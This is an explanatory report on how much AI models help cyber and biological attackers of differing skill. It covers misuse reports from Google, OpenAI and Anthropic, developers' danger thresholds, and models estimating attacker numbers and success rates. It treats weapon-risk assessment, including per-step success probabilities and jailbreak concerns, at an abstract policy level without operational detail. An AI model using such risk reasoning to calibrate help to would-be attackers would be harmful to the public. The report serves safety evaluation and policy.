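A large set of records gives a broader view of what most attackers want from AI than a few striking cases can. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with databases of past incidents, to choose representative kinds of attack. These included phishing (tricking people with fake messages), malware and the use of previously unknown flaws.

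They considered how much time, labour and specialist knowledge each stage of an attack normally takes, and how hard it is to repeat against many targets. They then asked how far AI could reduce each of these obstacles. Finding an unknown flaw can take experts months, so AI that did this well would remove a barrier that keeps most attackers out. Gathering information about a phishing victim takes more patience than expertise, so automating it would mainly let attackers target more people.

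In the researchers' tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash did much better on some types of challenge than on others.

| Type of challenge | Share solved |
| --- | --- |
| Hiding an attack | 40% |
| Developing malware | 30% |
| Gathering information | 11% |
| Exploiting flaws | 6% |

They concluded that AI in early 2025 let attackers work faster and at larger scale but did not fundamentally change what they could do. They also thought that earlier tests had paid too little attention to how AI could help attackers stay hidden and keep their access. That criticism remains more relevant than the scores. The 6% score for exploiting flaws is far out of date now that the two Astra models have beaten AISI's hardest network.

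The 12,000 attempts provide little evidence about skill, because Rodriguez and colleagues do not sort them by the attackers' ability or report how many led to a successful attack. The Gemini activity they describe came from known advanced hacking groups, a label that security companies mostly use for government-backed teams. Such groups need less basic help, which may be one reason the study found gains in speed and scale.

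Google's later reports suggest that the gains have grown. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) still described them as gains in productivity. By May, the group was reporting a shift towards AI use on an industrial scale. It also reported that, for the first time, it had found an attacker with a zero-day exploit (one for a previously unknown flaw) that it believed AI had helped to develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google's discovery may have prevented this. The exploit shows capability uplift, rather than only a saving of time, if the attacker could not have written it without AI.

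### Judging skill from requests

AI developers usually have to infer an attacker's skill from what the person asks a model to do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who made some requests that required deep knowledge of Windows and others for routine jobs, such as generating passwords in bulk. OpenAI called another set of users, who wrote in Chinese, technically competent but unsophisticated. They had discussed details of encryption but later protected their traffic with a single fixed key.

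A mistake like that is fairly good evidence of limited skill, but the difficulty of a request is a less reliable sign of how skilled the attacker is. An expert may look like a beginner because they use a chatbot only for boring work, and a beginner may seem to know a great deal because they pasted in an error message from code that AI wrote.

OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given the malware developer anything the developer couldn't have found in several public sources. This finding doesn't show whether the developer could have used that information without the models' help.

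In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) scored the risk posed by each of the 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The score ran from 0 to 100 and combined the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible damage. When technical skill was removed from the score, its correlation with the remainder was only 0.28, so skill accounted for roughly 8% of the variation in the remainder (0.28 squared).

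Skilled attackers may do more damage but need less help from the model. A score that adds damage to the model's contribution could then show only a weak link with skill, even if skill strongly affected both. A weak link would therefore not mean that skill has little effect on uplift.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year studied to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues also saw more low- and mid-skilled attackers using AI during live operations, not just to prepare for them. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the percentages may not hold for all the attackers Anthropic banned.

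### Who gets caught, and who writes the report

These reports include only attacks that somebody noticed. Careless attackers are easier to notice, and AWS learned so much about the criminal in its report because of an unprotected server. A skilled team that hid its AI use well would be missing. Companies also choose which of the attacks they find to report, and Anthropic acknowledges that its cases "aren't typical misuse". A beginner who tries an attack with a chatbot's help and fails is unlikely to be included, so the low-skilled attackers in the reports are probably much more successful than most low-skilled people who try.

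The company that made the model often writes the account of an attack, and it may want to show that its safeguards work, that its model gave attackers nothing new, or that the model is very capable. Anthropic stresses that attackers in its 2026 hacking cases did not use its most capable and heavily guarded models. OpenAI stresses that its models refused openly malicious requests. AWS did not name the AI services in its case, but it sells security products and recommends several in the report.

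Each developer also sees only part of what an attacker does. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), attackers may use different models at different points in an operation. A developer whose model handles only the easy parts could underestimate both the attacker's skill and how much AI helped overall. Developers cannot see what most attackers do after they leave the platform, and OpenAI could not verify what the malware developer who had used its models did next.

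### The attack without AI

In its 2026 report, Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm attackers caused with AI than they would have without it, and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an attack. Its investigators can observe only the attack with AI, so they have to estimate what the attacker would have achieved without it.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes North Korean workers who used Claude to get and keep remote technology jobs under false pretences, and who appeared unable to do basic technical tasks without it. But many competent programmers now hand basic tasks to AI, so frequent use does not show that someone could not do the tasks alone. The AWS attacker's records of failure are stronger evidence of limited ability, though they do not show how many devices the same person could have broken into with older automated tools.

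The number of successful attacks would not show how much AI helped either. Suppose that 1,000 low-skilled people use AI to attack companies and ten succeed. A report on the most notable cases might describe three of the ten. The report would be the same whether nine of the 1,000 would have succeeded without AI or none would have. Randomised trials can estimate how many people would have succeeded without AI, but they have mostly tested volunteers on practice targets.

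Banning attackers from a model does not necessarily show what they could do without AI. In one of the biology cases, the operator of a service that gave scientists unauthorised access to Claude returned within days of being banned, and changed the service to send sensitive questions to other companies' more permissive models. Even if the ban had worked, the realistic alternative to Claude for users like these was another model.

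## Which attackers the developers' danger thresholds describe

A model that gives little help to a state-backed team may help a student a great deal, so developers have to decide in advance whose gains would be too dangerous. They do this by setting capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which their policies call for stronger safeguards. Most thresholds for biological and chemical weapons describe the attacker whom the model would help, usually either a person with a basic technical education or an expert trying to make something new. Developers give much less attention to people whose skills fall between these two levels.

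The main policies are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Their wording changes often, and Anthropic alone issued five versions between February and July 2026. The definitions in the table come from Anthropic's July 2026 version, OpenAI's April 2025 version and Google DeepMind's September 2025 version.

| Threshold | Attacker | What the model can do |
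| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree | Significantly help them make or obtain a known weapon and use it |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A "well-resourced team" that lacks a world-leading specialist | Replace the specialist in developing a new weapon |
| OpenAI, High | A novice, meaning "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | Give meaningful help in making a known weapon |
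| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody at all | Enable the expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do all the work without people |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift 1 | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Add to the expected harm on a severe scale |

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. None of the novices in these definitions is a complete beginner. Anthropic gives the example of someone with a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, which would include a computer scientist who has never worked in a laboratory. OpenAI's definition seems to exclude that person because it uses the word "relevant".

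### What CB-1 and CB-2 require

Anthropic does not tie CB-1 to a test score, and it says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model has reached the level. It still treats its recent models as having CB-1 capabilities. In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic says it would classify the model this way by default unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary. A model therefore gets the safeguards even if nobody has shown that it can help a science graduate make a weapon. This is sensible when trials are as inconclusive as the eight-week laboratory study.

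CB-2 describes a much more capable attacker, a partly informed team working on a large scale. In footnotes to the policy, Anthropic gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from leading universities. The team lacks a specialist of a rare kind, with perhaps a few hundred in the world. A model reaches CB-2 if it lets the team do without that specialist through the whole process, from design and testing to release, and if the weapon could cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

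Anthropic recommends different protection at each level. At CB-1, developers should make a strong case that individuals and relatively small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The safeguards include making jailbreaks hard to rely on and guarding against opportunistic theft of the model. At CB-2, the safeguards should also hold against well-funded attackers with skilled staff. Anthropic expects this to require roughly the fourth of RAND's five security levels for AI models.

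Anthropic clarified its reasoning for the lower level in a 2025 revision. It was concerned about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and a widely shared jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this. The few employees who might be able to steal the model did not change that risk much.

### A close call on Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2 but called this a "much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It thought the model might already be able to replace a world-class expert in a few areas.

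The strongest evidence for CB-2 was the plant-science exercise in which two teams of general biologists beat all the specialist teams. Anthropic also gave weight to a test of predicting whether altered shells of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would assemble correctly. Mythos 5 had the highest median score of any model tested. When the researchers supplied potentially misleading training data, most other recent models did worse, but Mythos 5 did about as well as before, which Anthropic took as a sign of better scientific judgement. Several expert testers said the model had done work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant.

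The model had two main weaknesses. It recombined published knowledge well but rarely produced anything reviewers considered new, and when it did, users needed expertise to tell promising ideas from speculation. It also had poor strategic judgement. It carried out plans despite flaws it had detected, and overlooked how errors would add up over a long project. Anthropic could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory, so nobody knows whether the better ones would have worked.

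The decision depended heavily on the difference between helping a team and replacing one of its members. Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and "materially increase their chances of success". A model can do this and still fall short of CB-2. For example, a team might have a 10% chance of success alone, 25% with the model and 60% with the specialist. The model multiplies the team's chance by 2.5, which is substantial uplift, but it adds only 15 percentage points, less than a third of the 50 that the specialist would add.

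Automated tests were not enough to answer the question. Mythos 5 scored above the 90th percentile of 57 people from the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology on a task that involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences. Anthropic regards the task as an early indicator, "necessary but insufficient", because a real project has many other steps. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that this task, which dates from May, was also the newest automated test for CB-2 that its authors knew of. The determination therefore relied mostly on exercises with a few people and on expert opinion.

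Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September, with "some uncertainty". It found only modest gains over Mythos 5 and noted that the new model made mistakes that took significant expertise to catch. The company has experts rate a model's help from 0 to 4, a scale with the intermediate levels that the thresholds lack. Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median score of 2, the same as Mythos Preview. No expert had yet given any model a 4, which means rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's.

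### The wording changed two weeks earlier

Anthropic revised the threshold for new weapons on 26 May 2026, 14 days before it released Mythos 5. According to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026), the company made the change to track the threat of concern more closely. An earlier threshold, added in March 2025, covered models that "could substantially uplift the development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs".

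Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new definition considers only whether a model replaces scarce expertise, not the other ways it could help. The objection has merit, because Anthropic itself thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". If the threshold had still been substantial uplift to a state programme, it would have been much harder to argue that the model fell short.

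The dates do not show that Anthropic changed the threshold to let the model pass. It had rewritten the whole policy in February, so the May revision may not have replaced the 2025 wording directly. Fable 5 also got stricter safeguards despite the finding of "not crossed". Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of weapons questions was enough, partly because it feared that well-resourced attackers would seek help with risky research. Fable 5 therefore passed most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker Opus 4.8.

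Wider blocking of this kind is most of what Anthropic's plan requires at CB-2, so reaching that threshold would have changed little for ordinary users. It would have mattered more for protecting the model from theft. Anthropic kept its existing security and acknowledged that a determined, sophisticated state could have a significant chance of accessing the model's biological abilities without safeguards. It did not think such states were making this a priority.

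A short article by gentic.news argues that because these abilities are hard to measure, developers are biased towards deciding that a model has not crossed a threshold. It proposes intermediate warning levels. The bias is plausible for CB-2, where Anthropic looked for evidence that the model could replace a specialist, but much less so for CB-1, where doubt counts in favour of stronger safeguards.

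### OpenAI's High and Critical

OpenAI's two levels for biology and chemistry resemble Anthropic's. A model reaches High if it helps a novice make a known threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it completes the whole process through connected equipment without human intervention. The expert criterion requires less than Anthropic's CB-2, because a model could enable an expert without replacing a specialist. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

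Like Anthropic, OpenAI has applied the lower level as a precaution. When it released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, it treated the system as High in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

OpenAI's definitions for cyberattacks describe what the model can do, not how skilled the attacker is. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. A model is Critical if it can, without human intervention, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

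Under that last test, the attacker has to supply little more than the goal. The test suits agents that do all the work, but it is less useful for a model that needs a skilled person to guide it. Such a model could make professional hackers much more dangerous without meeting the test.

OpenAI rates both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical in cyber. The models' success on AISI's simulated company network is outside evidence that they meet the part of the Critical definition about general goals, though the accidental head start and the lack of defenders weaken that evidence. Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets is evidence to the contrary. The other part of the definition concerns "many" critical systems, and a test on one simulated network cannot establish what a model would do against them.

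Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, although Fable 5 has cyber classifiers. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the company leaves cyber out of its core threats. He says he understands the argument that such attacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks Anthropic needs to deal with them in practice.

### Google DeepMind's resource-based level

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The level for weapons of mass destruction describes attackers by their resources. A model reaches the level for cyber uplift if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm, but the level does not specify who receives the help.

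Money and knowledge often go together, but a biologist with a doctorate may have little money, and a wealthy group may include no scientists. A level defined by resources can include the biologist without anyone having to decide whether a doctorate counts as a "basic" background. But two evaluators could both test "low-resourced" people and get very different results if one recruited undergraduates and the other recruited laboratory scientists.

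### One model, three attackers

Suppose that making a known weapon takes four independent steps, and that a model raises anyone's chance of succeeding at the third step to 0.9 and does nothing else. A science graduate with no laboratory experience has a 0.1 chance at each step. A laboratory scientist from a neighbouring field has a 0.9 chance at every step except the third, where the chance is 0.1. A well-resourced team has a 0.9 chance at all four steps but wants a new weapon, which requires a fifth step, inventing it. Without a world-leading specialist, the team has a 0.05 chance at that step.

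| Attacker | Overall chance without the model | With the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Science graduate, known weapon | 0.01% | 0.09% |
| Laboratory scientist, known weapon | 7.3% | 65.6% |
| Well-resourced team, new weapon | 3.3% | 3.3% |

The model clearly does not reach CB-2, because it does not help with invention. It also does not reach OpenAI's Critical level. It probably reaches Google DeepMind's level if the laboratory scientist has modest means and the weapon could do severe harm.

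CB-1 is harder to apply. The science graduate still fails more than 999 times in 1,000, so a trial of only such people would almost certainly find no effect. But someone could argue that a ninefold increase is "significant" help, since the policy does not specify whether to measure a ratio or a difference. Whether the model crosses CB-1 also depends on whether the laboratory scientist counts as a person with a basic technical background. If "basic" is a minimum, the model crosses CB-1 easily. If it means the person knows only the basics, the definition excludes the attacker who gains most. OpenAI's High level has the same ambiguity.

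### The attacker in the middle

None of the three policies explicitly mentions a person who can do most of what a known weapon requires but is stopped by one gap. Google DeepMind's level can include that person because it does not mention skill. CB-2 covers a team with one gap, but only if the team wants a new weapon and lacks one of the rarest kinds of expertise in the world.

Anthropic often runs its tests with people whose knowledge falls between a science graduate's and a weapons specialist's. Its trials of written virology procedures used biologists with doctorates but no weapons background, who know far more than the science graduate in CB-1. If these biologists did well, that would not show that the graduate could do the same, though it would show a danger that the definition doesn't clearly describe. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also asked its science fellows, who had scientific training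 but were not weapons specialists, to plan a new or enhanced agent. Reviewers rated the fellows' plans only marginally feasible, while the experts rated their own scenarios largely feasible. The comparison is rough because the raters differed, but it suggests that the user's knowledge still affected the quality of the plans that the same model helped to produce.

The omission matters less once a model counts as CB-1. A classifier can block a dangerous request regardless of the user's skill, and the safety case that Anthropic recommends at that level covers individuals and small teams whatever their training. The partly informed attacker then faces the same safeguards as the novice. Vetted scientists can apply for fewer restrictions, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes this arrangement as recently expanded.

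The risk is greater with a model just below the lower threshold. A developer might test it on beginners, find no uplift and release it without these safeguards, even if the model closes the one gap that keeps thousands of trained people from carrying out an attack. That mistake would be especially serious if anyone could download the model.

### Fixed and moving baselines

Thresholds also need a baseline. OpenAI compares a novice's chances with those of someone who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For CB-2, Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline, but its definition of CB-1 includes no date.

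A fixed baseline date prevents small increases in capability from adding up unnoticed (the "boiling frog" problem) and stops a developer from escaping a threshold by pointing to an equally capable rival model. Anthropic's severity scale for jailbreaks uses a moving baseline, so the two approaches can give different results for the same model. A model might help a science graduate far more than anything available in 2021 but add nothing to what a rival released last month.

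### What official guidance asks for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, does not set a skill level for the attacker. Its description of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk includes significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors and significantly increasing the impact they could achieve. Lower barriers mostly help people who could not otherwise attempt an attack, while greater impact can also come from experts. A model that closes one gap for a trained scientist also lowers a barrier to entry, because that gap was what stopped the scientist. But the code leaves developers to define their own risk levels, so a company can sign it and still use thresholds that describe only novices and experts.

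The code also calls for evaluators to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could. This matters for the middle attacker, who may ask the model better questions than the beginners in a trial do.

In the United States, the standards agency NIST gave more detailed advice in its January 2025 draft guidance on misuse of powerful models. It recommended that developers describe particular threats, including who the attackers are and what they want to do, and consider how much risk a model adds to what existing technology already allows. A developer following this advice could profile a scientist who lacks one skill. But the guidance was voluntary, and it did not require that profile or set one baseline for everyone.

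In its February 2025 principles for evaluating safeguards, the UK AI Security Institute asks developers to state which attackers their safeguards are meant to stop and what they assume about those attackers. Developers choose which attackers to list. If one listed only novices, the omission would be visible to an outside reviewer, but the reviewer would still have to notice it.

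## Whether novices or experts should weigh more in an assessment

Developers set separate thresholds for novices and experts, but whoever decides whether to release a model has to weigh both groups' gains together. A tiny gain for a very large group can lead to as many attacks as a large gain for a handful of people. The case for concentrating on novices rests mainly on their numbers, and the case for experts mainly on timing. Weighing the groups also requires knowing how many people in each want to cause mass harm, and nobody has a good estimate.

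### The head count

A common argument for giving novices more weight rests on the assumption that one person in a million would kill millions of people if given the chance. That makes 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among the roughly 200,000 who have a doctorate in biology. With 1,500 such novices for each such expert, experts are more dangerous as a group only if each is more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice. In the earlier three-step example, the expert's unaided chance was 729 times the novice's, so novices would be about twice as dangerous as a group even without AI.

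This calculation assumes that experts are no more likely than anyone else to want to do it. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research institute GovAI, assumes that they are much more likely. Righetti estimates that 0.3 per million laboratory biologists with doctorates would try to make a virus as a weapon in a given year, compared with 0.03 per million people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 0.01 per million of everyone else. If biologists with doctorates are 30 times as likely as the general public to try, the 0.2 experts become 6, and the experts are about 15 times as dangerous as the novices.

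Experts may be more likely than novices to attempt a biological attack. Biologists are more aware that such an attack is possible, and people who think they would probably succeed within three months have more reason to start than people who expect a year of work and a 1% chance of success. Righetti cites a database with 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024, about half of whom seem to have had a science or engineering degree. Such graduates make up roughly a tenth of the people in his model, which would make them about ten times as likely to try. But 13 cases are very few, and the database probably misses untrained people who gave up after a week.

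The 300 million Americans also include children and people who could not afford the equipment, which Righetti puts at $10,000 to $100,000. Many of the rest would soon give up. He estimates that of the would-be attackers who worked for a month, about a third would continue for three months and only 8% for a year. In a survey he uses, the median forecaster gave a science or engineering graduate a 0.8% chance of making a virus after three months of effort and 7% after twelve. Most novices would therefore quit while their chances were still close to zero. An AI model could make this group much more dangerous by helping them succeed sooner, even if it did not help the few who would have kept going.

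### Who can use a new ability first

Experts know what to ask and can recognise a good answer, so they can use a model's new ability as soon as it appears. Novices may have to wait for a model that can handle badly written questions and help with more of the work. Experts may therefore have been getting dangerous help for years by the time a trial shows novices succeeding.

This argument supports testing experts first, but it does not show that experts account for more of the danger. Novices could pose the larger threat even if signs of uplift appear later among them.

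Experts don't always gain first, either. In the reverse-engineering study, AI nearly doubled the novices' scores but hardly changed the experts'. A trial of specialists who already succeed almost every time could find no uplift even if the same model gave other people knowledge they lacked. Tests on partly informed people are likely to give an earlier warning, because these people still need good answers and know enough to use them.

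The delay between experts and novices may also be short. When an agent supplies the skill, as Claude Code did on RAND's hacking challenges, a single new product can bring novices close to the level of people with years of training. The delay is probably longer for laboratory work, because people still have to do most of it by hand.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

People who worry most about experts often point out that past attackers had scientific training. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had members with graduate degrees working on biological weapons in the 1990s. The US Department of Justice concluded that Bruce Ivins, a government anthrax researcher who died before he could stand trial, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001.

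Aum had money and scientists but failed repeatedly with biological agents, then turned to the nerve gas sarin. According to Righetti, it plausibly failed to produce botulinum toxin because its equipment was not sterile. The cult resembled a partly informed attacker, and good advice at the right point might have made it far more dangerous. Ivins, if he was responsible, already had the knowledge and access he needed, so a chatbot would probably have added little. His case shows that experts can be dangerous, but it is weak evidence that AI makes them more so.

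Safeguards on a model may also do little to stop someone like Ivins. Chan and colleagues observe that insiders, whether or not they use AI, can get around the checks and monitoring that would stop an outsider.

History is a poor guide to who would attack if the work became easier, because until now hardly anyone without training could have got far. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mostly to technological limits and predicts that many more people would be interested if those limits fell. The opposite view also has some support, because easier methods would not change some attackers' preferences. Righetti notes that al-Qaeda and ISIS steered their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person, and that many terrorists care more about drawing attention to a cause than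 about killing as many people as possible.

### Adding up the groups

The head count and the size of each person's gain belong in the same sum. For each group, an assessor multiplies the number of would-be attackers (N) by the gain in each one's chance of success (G) and the harm per success (H), then adds the results:

extra expected harm = N₁G₁H₁ + N₂G₂H₂ + N₃G₃H₃

The table uses the gains from the earlier three-step example, in which a model helps with one step. The head counts are invented. Everyone makes one attempt, and every success does the same harm.

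| Group | Would-be attackers | Gain from help with one step | Extra successes | Extra successes if an agent raises everyone to 0.729 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novices | 1,000 | 0.008 | 8 | 728 |
| Partly informed attackers | 10 | 0.648 | 6.48 | 6.48 |
| Experts | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the model helps with only one step, ten partly informed people add nearly as many successes as a thousand novices. The partly informed group would add more harm than the novices if it had three more people, or if each of its successes did 25% more harm. An assessor who tested only novices would miss about 45% of the extra successes. When an agent does every step, novices account for 99% of the extra successes.

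The weight given to novices and experts should depend on how much of the job the model can do. If it fills one gap in an attacker's knowledge, an assessor should focus most on the people who have only that gap, even if there are few of them. If it can do the whole job, the number of people who can access it matters most.

The assumption of equal harm is also questionable. Chan and colleagues expect states and similarly well-resourced groups to gain relatively little from AI because they can already do so much. But they think even modest improvements could matter more in absolute terms when combined with specialist staff and advanced equipment. In the sum, such a group would have a small G and a large H.

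A model can also change how many people try. If news of its abilities doubled the number of novice attackers to 2,000, they would have 18 successes with one-step help, compared with 1 for the original 1,000 without it. That is 17 extra successes, more than twice the 8 in the table. A trial that measured only the gain in each person's chance of success would leave out more than half of this increase.

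### Righetti's estimate for lone attackers

Righetti gives a fuller version of the calculation for individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic. His model multiplies six quantities: the number of people with the relevant education and enough money, their chance of succeeding in the laboratory, their chance of overcoming practical obstacles such as the police, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release kills at least 10,000 people, and the average number of deaths if it does.

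In his main AI scenario, a future system helps people make a virus as complex as influenza and plan an attack. He assumes it would raise laboratory success from 20% to 40% for biologists with doctorates, from 1% to 11% for science and engineering graduates, and from 0.1% to 1% for everyone else. The table multiplies his central estimates for each group. For practical success outside the doctoral group, he gives both 26% and 33%, and the table uses 26%.

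| Group | People worldwide | Expected releases per 1,000 years, baseline | With the AI system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory biologists with doctorates | 150,000 | 6.0 | 12 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1.6 | 34 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.5 | 10 |

Experts account for about three-quarters of the baseline danger but only about an eighth of the increase. Both sides can therefore cite the same figures, depending on whether they ask who is dangerous now or whom AI would make more dangerous. Deciding whether to release an AI model should depend mostly on the increase.

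The experts' large share of the baseline comes from the assumed difference in intent. If all three groups were equally likely to try, the biologists' share would fall to about a sixth. Intent also affects the increase. Righetti assumes that easier success would double the share of non-experts who try, and that doubling accounts for nearly half of the increase in the table.

Across the whole model, he estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to 1.05%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. His 90% range for the 1.05% estimate is 0.15% to nearly 13%. The scenario assumes a possible future system, and the eight-week laboratory trial suggests that AI models from mid-2025 were well short of it.

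The 20 million graduates also include both biology graduates with some laboratory experience and software engineers with none. An average success rate of 11% could mean that everyone has about the same small chance, or that one person in nine is almost certain to succeed and the others are almost certain to fail. If the second is closer to the truth, most of the modeled increase from non-experts would come from partly informed people.

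Eleven reviewers (six subject experts and five experienced forecasters) made their own estimates. The subject experts' median for the AI scenario was 0.6% a year, a little over half of Righetti's estimate. Some reviewers' ranges did not overlap. The reviewers had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning before they answered, which may have moved their medians closer to his.

### The number of steps

The size of each group matters less when an attack has many difficult steps. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, model a biological release as a chain of independent steps. They assume many weak actors and very few powerful ones, and that the chance of passing each step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. In their model, a powerful actor is the likely source of a successful attack with many steps. As the number of steps falls, weaker actors quickly become the more likely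 source.

As a simplified example, if a novice has a 0.1 chance of succeeding at each step and an expert has a 0.9 chance, each additional step multiplies the ratio of the expert's chance of completing the task to the novice's by 9.

| Steps | Novices needed to match one expert |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 81 |
| 3 | 729 |
| 4 | 6,561 |

With 1,500 novices to each expert, as in the head-count argument, an attack is more likely to come from an expert if it takes four steps and from a novice if it takes three. An AI model that reliably did one of the four steps for everyone could therefore make novices the greater threat, even though the other three steps were as hard as before.

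Sandberg and Nelson also find that, when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on who can succeed. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that testing whether a new organism would spread in the real world is so much harder than the other steps that only well-resourced groups acting deliberately could cause a global catastrophe. He thinks AI would not remove this barrier, because the missing information has to come from the environment. He would therefore put more effort into intelligence work to detect large weapons programmes, and less into controlling what large numbers of people can access.

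Montague says he is correcting Sandberg and Nelson, who he says place most of the danger in the large class of weak actors. But in their abstract they call powerful actors the likely source unless the steps are few, which is closer to his own position. Montague's estimate that testing is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than earlier steps comes from reasoning, not measurement, and it applies to new organisms with catastrophic effects. Righetti's model is about attacks with a known disease, which could still do great harm.

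### Nine experts and one ransomware attack

The December 2025 cyberattack model by Murray and colleagues has much the same structure. It multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. Counting attempts matters more for cyberattacks than for biology because a criminal can send thousands of fraudulent messages in the time it takes to prepare one laboratory experiment.

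The nine scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In seven of them, the AI of late 2025 raised the estimated risk. No single factor accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios, so an assessment that measured only the chance of success would often miss much of the increase.

The researchers approached 43 human experts, and nine estimated the values for ransomware attacks on small companies. They gave their estimates, discussed them and then revised them. They disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chances of success, partly because a probability can't exceed 1 but a count can. One expert's value for AI-assisted attackers was only a third of the value without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

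Language models supplied the estimates for the other eight scenarios, and these were generally lower than human experts would have given, judging by the ransomware attack, where the researchers could compare the two. The models' estimates of the attack's chances of success were within 6% of the experts' on average, but some of their estimates for counts and damage were up to 70% lower. The experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the models'. If the models underestimated some kinds of attacker more than others, the comparison between amateurs and states would also be wrong.

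Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage, though the numbers are still useful for finding out what people disagree about. In both their model and Righetti's, some of the widest uncertainty is about how many people would attack, which the head-count argument depends on.

### What trials with experts would add

Trials can measure how much a model helps people at each level of knowledge, but they can't count would-be attackers. One proposal for experts is a crossover trial, in which each person works both with and without AI. This design suits experts because they differ from one another much more than beginners do. It is hard to treat a researcher with three years of laboratory work as equivalent to a professor with twenty.

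If people's scores on the two tasks have a correlation of 0.6, and nothing carries over from the first task to the second, a crossover needs about a fifth as many people as a trial with separate groups. The fraction is (1 − 0.6)/2. A comparison would then take about 20 experts instead of 100.

Researchers would also have to choose the right experts. Testing people in their own speciality would mostly show how much time AI saves. Testing scientists from a neighbouring field, who can do most of a task but regularly fail at one known point, would show whether AI helps them past that point. Assessors would then have a measured gain for partly informed people, which most current evidence lacks, and could check assumptions like Righetti's that AI doubles success among biologists with doctorates.

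Time savings are harder to include in the sum. If AI cut the time for a task by 40%, a team could do about 1.7 times as much work in a year. A criminal group that attacks constantly could then carry out many more attacks, but a person who plans only one would perhaps carry out no more.

Some people want both the AI and comparison conditions to include everything a real attacker could use, such as forums, email and specialist software, so that AI is the only difference. That is sensible for most tools, but a trial that lets its experts ask anyone for help could underestimate the uplift. Unlike an honest scientist, an attacker who gets stuck may avoid asking a colleague because the question would attract attention, so a model may provide help the attacker would otherwise go without.

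Evaluators could also test the claim that experts gain first by giving the same tasks to beginners, partly informed scientists and specialists each time a major model came out. If trained people improved several releases earlier than beginners, developers could use their results as an early warning. Those results would give no advance warning if all the groups improved with the same model.
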